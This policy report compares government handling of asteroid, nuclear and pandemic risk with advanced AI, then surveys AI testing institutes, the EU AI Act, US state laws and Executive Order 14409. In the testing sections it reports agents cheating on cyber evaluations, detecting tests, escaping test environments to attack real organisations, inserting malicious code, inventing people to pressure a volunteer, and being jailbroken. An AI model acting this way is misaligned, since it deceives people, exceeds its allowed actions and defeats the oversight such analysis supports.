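When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread across four new countries, and nobody could be sure who would guard them. Researchers at Harvard and Stanford had already been studying the problem, mostly with money from a private foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, according to the Commonwealth Club. The foundation says its president, David Hamburg, set up its nuclear security programme in 1983. Hamburg also brought the Harvard professor Ashton Carter together with two senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar, according to Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report*.

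Many members of Congress disliked paying a former enemy, and Nunn had just withdrawn a broader $1 billion aid plan for lack of support. On 21 November 1991, Carter presented the group's findings to senators. Within weeks Congress passed the Soviet Threat Reduction Act, usually called Nunn–Lugar. It allowed the Pentagon to move $400 million from other defence accounts to help secure and destroy the weapons, according to the Cato Institute, which opposed the programme as wasteful and dangerous.

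It is hard to separate the foundation's influence from the shock of the failed coup in Moscow that August, and some accounts come from people with a stake in the programme's reputation. But the researchers clearly had a specific plan ready when the crisis came, and several then went into government to carry it out. Carter and a Stanford colleague, William Perry, both later served as secretary of defence, and the Carnegie official who had funded Carter's work joined the National Security Council staff, according to the Pentagon.

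By May 2013 the programme had deactivated 7,616 nuclear warheads, against a target of 9,265, and had destroyed 33 missile submarines and 155 bombers, according to the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which runs the programme. The agency counts warheads as deactivated when it destroys the missiles that would have carried them, so the figure does not show how many warheads were dismantled. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which had inherited the world's third, fourth and eighth largest arsenals, gave up all their nuclear weapons.

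The programme kept its political support through several changes of president in both countries, as Russia Matters describes, and George W. Bush doubled its funding after the attacks of September 2001. But American teams could work at Russian sites only with Russia's permission. The 1992 agreement that gave them access expired in June 2013, and Russia accepted only a narrower replacement. At the end of 2014, months after annexing Crimea, Russia stopped most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security. A later DTRA history, covering more than 25 years, still gives the total removed as 7,616 warheads, so removals had apparently stopped by 2013. The programme has continued in other countries.

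Nongovernmental nuclear work then lost its largest private funder. The MacArthur Foundation had paid for some of the meetings where Nunn and Lugar discussed ideas with outside experts. In 2021 it announced it would stop making nuclear grants, after an evaluation found no clear path to its main goal. Politico reported at the time that the foundation had given more than $100 million since 2014, and that some programmes depended on it for over half their annual budgets. The foundation had wound down its grants by the time it published *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* (2024).

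Researchers therefore had to find new funding just as Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine made nuclear war a more pressing concern. In April 2025 Carnegie, Longview Philanthropy and other donors launched a shared fund of $10.2 million over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is roughly a third of MacArthur's earlier annual spending, though the donors may also make separate grants. Government money is a poor substitute for donors' money in much of this work, because independent analysts often criticise government policy.

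### Pandemics

The British government recognized on its own that pandemics were dangerous. Its first national risk register, published in 2008, rated pandemic influenza as the emergency with the greatest impact. The government bought drugs, including £424 million worth of the influenza treatment Tamiflu by 2013, according to the National Audit Office. It also rehearsed for a pandemic. In 2019 an international index of health security ranked the United Kingdom second in the world.

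Covid-19 contributed to more than 230,000 deaths in the UK by the end of 2023. The National Audit Office put the cost of the government's pandemic measures at about £376 billion. In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had failed its citizens.

Much of the trouble began with the risk assessment. Officials planned around a single bad scenario for each danger and expected a severe pandemic to be influenza. The 2017 risk register allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza but only about 100 from a new infectious disease, so it gave readers little reason to prepare nationally for a new coronavirus.

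The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and it had the same weakness. It assumed that a new virus would spread whatever the government did, so it focused on treating the sick and coping with the dead, and included little on stopping transmission. Britain therefore had no system for mass testing and contact tracing that it could expand quickly, and no detailed plan for a lockdown.

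Rehearsals exposed some of these gaps. Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, simulated an influenza pandemic with about 950 participants and showed that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. Exercise Alice, earlier that year, simulated an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is caused by a coronavirus, and raised the need for contact tracing and quarantine. By the time Covid arrived, officials had acted on fewer than half of the lessons from Cygnus. Some of the staff who were supposed to do this work had been moved to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

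The Inquiry also found that responsibility was spread across a "labyrinthine" set of committees and agencies. The health ministry was the lead department, but it could not make the rest of government prepare for the closure of schools, borders and businesses in a pandemic. Expert advisers tended towards groupthink, and ministers did too little to challenge them.

Some of this is hindsight, since an influenza pandemic could have come first. Some of the influenza work also proved useful, such as a draft influenza pandemic bill that officials adapted into the emergency law of March 2020. But the SARS outbreak of 2003 had already shown that coronaviruses could spread between countries and kill. South Korea improved its testing and tracing after a MERS outbreak in 2015, while Britain did much less with the same information.

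### How AI compares

AI differs from each of these risks in ways that affect what a government could achieve.

| Risk | Measurable target | Opposing industry | Speed of change | State as a source of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Yes, the share found | None | Very slow | No |
| Soviet nuclear weapons | Yes, the weapons removed | Little | Sudden in 1991, then slow | Yes |
| Pandemics | Only for supplies and exercises | Little before an outbreak | Weeks, once an outbreak begins | Rarely |
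| Advanced AI | None agreed | Developers oppose some limits | Months | Partly |

NASA's target was useful even when NASA missed it, because Congress could see how far behind the agency was. With AI, nobody can count the dangerous systems that remain or say what share of the danger a safety measure removes. A government can instead set targets for its own work, such as testing every leading model before release or being able to cut off a rented data centre within an hour. But such targets can mislead. In planning for a pandemic, Britain's government could count its drugs and its exercises, but those counts didn't measure whether it could stop a virus from spreading.

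None of the three programmes had to restrain a profitable industry. Searching for asteroids and dismantling missiles gave contractors work, which helped to win support in Congress. Limits on AI could cost some of the world's most valuable companies a great deal, and governments depend on them for much of their information about the danger. The three programmes offer little guidance on how a government can stand firm against an industry that would lose money. Tobacco, fossil fuels and banking would be better comparisons.

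NASA's slow progress has been tolerable because the danger is so rare. The agency estimates that an asteroid of 140 metres or more hits Earth about once every 5,000 years, so a 20-year delay carries roughly a 1-in-250 chance of a strike. Amodei's warning about AI agents covered only the next 6 to 12 months. If he is roughly right, an AI programme that ran as late as the asteroid search would come too late to help. Covid is a closer comparison for speed, and it suggests that governments should build emergency capacity in advance.

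Of the three cases, Nunn–Lugar is the most like AI in who creates the danger. States had built the weapons, so the United States could reduce the risk only as long as Russia agreed. Governments also fund advanced AI, use it in their armed forces and could use it to hold on to power. An American agency cannot inspect a Chinese laboratory without China's consent, and may find it almost as hard to examine its own country's military projects. The Soviet case gives some hope that rivals can cooperate on a shared danger for two decades. But it involved a bankrupt partner that needed the money and had weapons it could no longer afford to keep, whereas the leading AI powers are investing heavily in a technology they want.

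Despite these differences, a law that creates a duty to reduce AI risk should also fund it, since the 2005 asteroid mandate achieved little until its budget grew. The body responsible also needs enough standing to compete with other government offices. An AI safety office inside a ministry that mainly promotes technology could end up like NASA's planetary defence office, with a serious mission but only one full-time official in charge.

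Researchers outside government should also have detailed proposals ready before a crisis, as Carter's group did. Governments will not necessarily fund those researchers, so donors who stop giving once a government takes over may weaken the people best placed to notice its mistakes.

The pandemic case is most relevant to Britain's current approach, which is to cover AI in its plans for existing types of emergency. This approach may help with an AI-assisted cyberattack, where the affected systems and the responsible officials are already known. It is less likely to prepare anyone for loss of control, which is not among the emergencies that officials expect to be severe, just as a new coronavirus was not in 2017.

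## What have governments built to assess and test advanced AI?

Governments have made the most progress on the least demanding parts of taking responsibility for AI risk: acknowledging the danger, assessing it, paying for research and testing particular models. Before 2023, almost no government employed people who could examine an advanced AI model. Britain and the United States now have institutes that test some models before the public can use them, but the institutes need the companies' permission to do so, and neither can block a release.

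### How officials describe the danger

By 2025 senior British officials were speaking openly about the risk of losing control of AI. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, wrote in a letter about Britain's AI testing institute that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. That October, according to the House of Lords Library, the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, described AI systems that evade human control as a potential future threat, though he said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

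Despite such statements, Britain's national risk register still classifies AI as a chronic risk. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 campaigners were still asking the government to recognise superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to national and global security.

### The American law on catastrophic risk

In December 2022, the U.S. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which covers global catastrophic risks of every kind, as part of a defence bill. The text in *Title 6* of the U.S. Code does not mention AI, but its examples of catastrophic threats include accidents with emerging technologies and deliberate misuse of them. It defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, a narrower definition than the Global Priorities Project's.

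The Act gives three main tasks to the homeland security department and its emergency agency, FEMA:

1. Assess global catastrophic risk with other departments, and report to Congress within a year and then every ten years. The report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, and separate estimates for the most worrying threats where these are feasible.
2. Add a strategy to each of the federal government's emergency plans for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, even if power, transport and other essential systems are out of action for a long time.
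3. Test that strategy in a national exercise within a year of completing it.

RAND, an American research organisation, carried out the assessment for the department and published it as the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024, ten months after the deadline for the report to Congress. It covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. RAND concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

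RAND described AI largely as something that could make other dangers worse, for example by helping to cause a pandemic or nuclear war, or by weakening institutions and infrastructure. It also considered whether people could lose power to AI systems. RAND's approach is broader than that of Britain's register.

The government may have completed the other two tasks, but neither the strategy nor an account of an exercise seems to be public. Either way, the strategy the Act requires is about looking after survivors, and it doesn't give anyone the job of preventing an AI catastrophe.

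The original bill came closer to giving someone ownership of catastrophic risk. The *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), as introduced in the U.S. Senate, would have required the president to set up a committee of senior officials within 90 days, with a representative of the president as one of its two chairs. The final law kept the assessment but dropped the committee. The ten-year interval between reports is also far too long for AI, with the next report not due until December 2033.

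### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has been testing advanced models since November 2023. The government set it up as the AI Safety Institute, then renamed it in February 2025 and announced that it would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised this turn towards defence because it believes that military use of advanced models creates security risks.

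The AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026, compared with just over 30 researchers in May 2024. Many came from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer, who was also the prime minister's AI adviser, had led a team at OpenAI. The institute has priority access to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion. It also funds outside research. The Alignment Project, which it helps to run, chose its first 60 projects in February 2026.

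The institute's budget was £66 million in 2025/26. The science ministry then planned to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025), less than a fifth of what the ministry planned to give the national weather service in 2026/27. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That would raise the annual budget to £100 million if it were spread evenly over the three years to 2029/30.

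### How the institute tests a model

A typical test has five stages:

1. A company agrees to give the institute access, often before the model's release. These agreements are voluntary, as Shepparton News reported.
2. The company may let testers switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. This shows what the model could do if someone got past its protections.
3. Testers give the model tasks. Many tests now use agents, which are AI systems that carry out a long series of steps without a person directing each one.
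4. Testers read the records of what the model did, to check whether it solved the task properly and whether it did anything unexpected.
5. The institute shares its findings with the company, informs British officials and allied governments, and publishes some of the results.

The tests cover several kinds of danger:

| Area | What the testers want to know |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Could the model help someone do dangerous laboratory work? |
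| Cyber | How much could it help an attacker, and could it carry out an attack alone? |
| Autonomy | Could it copy itself, do AI research or evade attempts to control it? |
| Safeguards | How easily can a user get past its protections? |
| Alignment and control | Does it behave as its developers intend, and can people contain it if it doesn't? |
| Human influence | Could people use it to manipulate others' views? |

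For a cyber test, engineers build a "range", a simulated network that resembles a real organisation's. An AI agent might have to break into one machine after another to find protected data. Testers can measure how far it gets and compare it with earlier models and human experts.

The result depends partly on how much computing power the agent is allowed to use. In July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget tests can make a model look less capable than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A well-funded attacker could let an agent work for much longer than a tester on a small budget could. Good testing is therefore likely to become more expensive as models improve.

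Models also behave in ways that make results harder to trust. The institute's updates for 2026 report cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. In another experiment, an agent inside a closed test environment worked out the institute's name and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Christiano's warning that models can detect tests therefore applies to government tests too, and a good result could mean either that a model is safe or that it recognised it was being tested.

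### What the tests have found

The UK's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The institute's published updates for 2026 cover at least eight newer ones. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The UK government said that companies' safeguards were improving, but that testers could still find weaknesses in every system they tried.

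In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos became the first model to complete one of the institute's cyber ranges, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed one of the institute's simulated attacks. The institute also found that the best freely downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber ability, a smaller gap than in 2025. A dangerous ability in a closed model may therefore be available to anyone within a year, whatever the developer does.

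The 2025 report found no harmful spontaneous behaviour in the models tested (UKTN, 2025), but the AI Security Institute observed some about seven months later. In July 2026, the institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, with their filters off and the internet available. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations (AI Security Institute, *Incident Report*, 2026).

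Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute recorded, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute was partly at fault. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and was slow to reconsider as they improved. Some of its instructions also misled agents into treating the task as solvable only by going beyond its limits. The activity went on for up to three days before general security monitoring detected it, and staff then stopped the tests within an hour. The institute has since started to restrict internet access and monitor tests as they run.

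This was useful evidence about loss of control, because nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. But it came from a small number of runs under unusual conditions, and the institute could not be sure when the agents understood that their targets were real. The incident also showed that a government can create some of the danger it is trying to measure. Testing institutes need outside scrutiny for the same reason companies do, and the institute said it would ask METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to review what had happened.

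### Do the results change what companies do?

The best evidence on government testing comes from companies' reports of fixing the flaws it found. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarises the voluntary work with the British and American institutes that OpenAI and Anthropic described in autumn 2025. OpenAI said the American testers had found a way for an attacker to take control of a session with its ChatGPT agent, and that it fixed the problem within one business day. Anthropic said it had redesigned some of its safeguards after government testers got past them.

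These accounts come from the companies, which had reason to present the partnership as a success. But the accounts describe specific faults and changes, so the tests probably did make some products safer. Companies have little reason to resist these fixes, because they are cheap and protect customers.

Cases where a government test made a company delay or cancel a model are much harder to find. The strongest candidate is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic held back from general release because of its cyber abilities. But Anthropic already had its own evidence of those abilities, so the institute's result may have confirmed the decision without causing it.

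A bad test result has no automatic consequence. The institute can tell the company and warn ministers, but the company decides what to do. A US executive order of June 2026 also contained no mechanism for stopping a release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

Tests can still help a government protect the likely victims. After the Mythos result, the Bank of England and the Treasury prepared to meet finance chiefs about the threat to banks. Anthropic's own warnings may have been enough to prompt that meeting, but an independent test gives officials better grounds to ask banks to spend money on defences.

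The institute's influence on its own government is easier to see. In a letter to Burnham in November 2026, it warned that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. It said that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reported. Burnham cited the letter the next day when he called for an agreement among the G20, a group of large economies. He was already talking to the heads of AI companies, so the letter was probably only one of his reasons.

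### When a company says no

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without first giving it to the British institute. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave comparable American organisations access and did not publicly explain the difference.

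Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) also reported that British officials feared American companies were becoming more protectionist, in line with the Trump administration, and that only Washington would do the testing. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

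One refusal does not mean that the voluntary system has collapsed, but this one came when the case for testing was especially strong. Only weeks before, an earlier Mythos model had caused most of the trouble in the institute's own tests. Eleven days after the new model's release, Amodei promised access for outside evaluators, but Britain has no legal means of enforcing that promise.

The institute can test downloadable models without anyone's permission, but only after their release. If it finds a danger then, it can warn people, but the developer can no longer withdraw every copy.

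### The American testing institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, a small fraction of its British counterpart's budget. In August 2024 the US institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and later that year it tested a model from each company jointly with the British institute.

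In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It told CAISI to focus on demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems. The administration also made CAISI the main government contact for companies that want voluntary testing and told it to oppose foreign rules that officials consider unfair to American companies.

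Much of the technical work continued under the new name. In July 2026 CAISI and the British institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it behind the leading closed American models in cyber ability. CAISI has also started developing standards for AI agents. But CAISI also promotes American technology abroad, which may make it harder for it to publish bad news about American companies. Britain's institute has a similar problem, since it belongs to a ministry that wants AI to bring economic growth.

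The public also has few ways to check how the American government uses such tests. Semafor reported in September that the administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and that groups on the left and right had asked for its release.

### How ready are other governments?

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed how prepared 24 countries were for risks from advanced AI. The organization is based in China, and most of the team that wrote the report came from institutions in Beijing, though one of the project's three leaders works at Cambridge. Thirteen of the countries were high-income, including Britain and the United States, and the other 11 included China, India and Brazil.

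The researchers looked for public evidence of 130 specific facts, such as whether a country had a legal duty to report AI incidents or had run an emergency exercise involving AI. They marked each one yes or no, then used the results to place the country in one of five tiers for each of 22 broader abilities. The top two tiers meant "relatively stable arrangements". Laws and institutions counted only if they existed by the end of August 2026, and the researchers did not treat adopting a rule as proof that a country had carried it out.

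| Ability | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Coordinating agencies and regulators | More than half |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Independent verification and review | More than 40% |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
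| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Limiting risks when a system is deployed | About a fifth |

Governments have been better at creating institutions than at doing technical evaluations or checking that companies keep their commitments. Worryingly, several countries also seem able to notice a new danger without having reliable arrangements to deal with it.

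The method has two limits. A "no" meant only that the researchers had found no evidence, so secretive governments may be more capable than they appear. Some of the facts were also weak signs of readiness. Independent verification, for example, included certificates for how organisations manage AI, which don't show that anyone has examined a dangerous model. So the shortage of technical skill could be larger than the table shows.

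The review also left out military AI and covered risks ranging from fraud to extinction, so it is only a rough guide to preparation for catastrophes. It gave no overall scores or rankings, which makes it less useful for comparing China with its rivals but also reduces the risk that the researchers' own governments influenced the main finding.

### Expertise without authority

Critics worry that the testing institutes offer reassurance without having authority over companies. A company can tell customers that government experts examined its model even if it ignored their advice. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill also has a reason to soften its criticism, particularly when many of its staff used to work for them. Britain's wider AI programme adds to this concern, because OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a new government biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits to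 use their models.

Members of Parliament have started to question the arrangement. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Commons science committee asked the government, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that it had waited almost two months for the institute to confirm a meeting. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being on a "delicate path", keeping Britain in touch with developments in the United States and China while calls for regulation grow.

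The institutes' defenders reply that no regulator had the necessary expertise in 2023, and that a regulator without it would have had to believe whatever companies claimed. The British institute now designs its own tests and shares its software with other researchers, and it has tried to defeat the systems companies use to monitor their own AI. It also publishes results that are awkward for companies and for itself. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did, and it disclosed its own mistakes in the July incident.

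The defence convincingly describes what the institutes have achieved, but legal powers might damage the cooperation that made this possible. Companies that now give testers access to an unfiltered model might offer only the legal minimum to an inspector who could punish them. However, a law could guarantee basic access before release and let companies offer more. Under the present system, the developer with the most to hide has the strongest reason to refuse a test, and the institute cannot require one.

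## What powers do governments have over dangerous AI models?

A testing institute can only ask for access to a model, but some governments can now demand information and fine companies that withhold it. The European Union has the widest legal powers. It can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, though so far it has only asked questions. The United States has no comparable law, yet in June 2026 its commerce secretary forced two leading models offline worldwide with a single letter. Britain has no law aimed at advanced AI.

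### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for model developers cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning versatile models powerful enough to cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, even if it is based elsewhere.

These developers must:

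- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few developers of the most advanced models. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

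The Commission's AI Office checks compliance, and has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The Commission can take increasingly strong steps:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If the answers are inadequate, it can examine the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can require the company to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk.
4. It can restrict the model's availability in the EU, or make the company withdraw it.

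A company that breaks the rules, gives misleading answers or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

### The first EU cases

The first cases concern two escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026: OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The office asked whether developers run models in environments the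 models cannot escape.

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December 2026, or in January if they are delayed, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a strong defence, because both incidents happened during testing. The Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads this exemption as covering everything until the model is first deployed, even if only inside the company.

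The Commission can also point to the Act's requirement that developers assess risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

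Whether the exemption for work before release applies may depend on which models were involved. It should not protect the developer of a model that was already on sale in Europe. Its application is less clear if a company was testing an unreleased model but also using it for its own work, and Apollo Research considers the rules for internal use of general-purpose models uncertain.

According to the Axios report on employees' fears, the most worrying models are ones that companies have built but not released. If the exemption covers these models, the EU's powers begin only after the riskiest stage. Even if the Commission wins outright, withdrawing a model from the European market does not stop its developer from running it in California.

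### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Each company must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and publish a report on each new advanced model. The law sets a low bar for "catastrophic", counting any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

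Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent.

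SB 53 leaves the contents of the safety plan largely to the company. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, defends this approach. It argues that early rules may be wrong because AI changes so quickly, but that waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed. It recommends letting companies design their own safeguards, requiring them to disclose the evidence behind them, and giving public bodies the means to check it.

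California requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in their own internal use of models. The EU may not be able to require this. State officials should therefore learn something about unreleased models, although the companies write the summaries themselves.

However, the incident reporting rules have a large gap. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began during testing and injured nobody, might not qualify. Ziosi and colleagues likewise conclude that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information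 about serious incidents.

The report's other findings suggest that California is still working out how to apply the law a year after passing it. The report discusses which companies the law should cover, how detailed safety plans should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also recommends that the state build up its capacity to evaluate models and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. This advice is useful to regulators, but it doesn't show that the law has made any model safer. One contributor to the report now works at California's emergency office, another at Anthropic and an adviser at OpenAI, which shows how small the pool of experts is.

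New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after establishing that it occurred, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also followed California's model, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

Neither California nor New York gives officials the power to stop a model, although legislators in both states have voted for stronger bills. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. New York's legislature passed a version of RAISE that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was removed in negotiations with the governor. A draft federal bill would temporarily override some of the state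 laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the main federal policy on advanced models on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects military networks, leads the judgement of which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". The tests and the threshold are classified.
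2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with anyone else.
4. The government and the developer choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model early to strengthen their defences.

A developer can refuse to take part without breaking any rule. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

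The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA for both helping to set the standard and judging models against it, which means nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes using government-funded research centres with security clearance as independent assessors, because they don't depend on AI developers for money. It also wants public criteria for choosing trusted partners. These changes would make the review more credible without revealing the tests to attackers.

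The review is also narrow because it measures only how useful a model would be for hacking, not whether the model could help make a biological weapon or resist human control. The order also directs prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI to break into computers. That does little about an attack that nobody told the AI to carry out, because a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at the company intended it.

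### Eighteen days offline

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. This was much more forceful than what the order allowed for, and it applied even to foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to a letter from five senators (U.S. Senate, 2026).

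According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government acted after a US company told officials that researchers had found a way to "jailbreak" the models, bypassing their safeguards to use their full cyber abilities. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the order completely.

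The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that such letters usually stop companies from selling chips to particular customers in China. No earlier letter had applied to every foreigner in the world.

Mayer Brown, a law firm, identifies several weaknesses in the legal case:

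- The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology.
- In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it may lack that power now.
- One of the rules it cited concerns military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered people from everywhere.

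An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the order so soon that a court had little time to rule while it was in force.

Officials slowed another release that month without issuing an order. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", the Miami Herald reported.

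OpenAI agreed, although Altman said this was not the long-term arrangement he wanted. The company had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so "voluntary" may overstate its freedom to refuse. But Axios's source said OpenAI had begun working with officials on the release before the Anthropic order.

Both supporters and opponents of regulation disliked how the government had acted. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to leading models could undermine the president's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The five senators supported action on AI risks but feared that sudden, secret decisions would push customers towards Chinese models. They asked the administration to explain its standards and legal authority, and how a company could appeal.

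Anthropic argued that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The June order did not meet those criteria, because officials kept both the letter and their initial reasons private. A company cannot easily fix a problem or challenge a decision without knowing the standard the government applied.

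### The unpublished testing framework

The voluntary review could have provided clearer rules. The White House finished the framework by its early August deadline but declined to publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The June order classified only the tests and the threshold, not the framework that explains how the review works. Some secrecy is sensible, since a list of tests could help people who want to misuse a model.

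The framework reportedly applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, although a person familiar with the briefing said it defined neither term clearly. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that the framework appears to leave out downloadable models. That would exempt many of the Chinese models that worry officials most, though a voluntary American review could probably do little about them.

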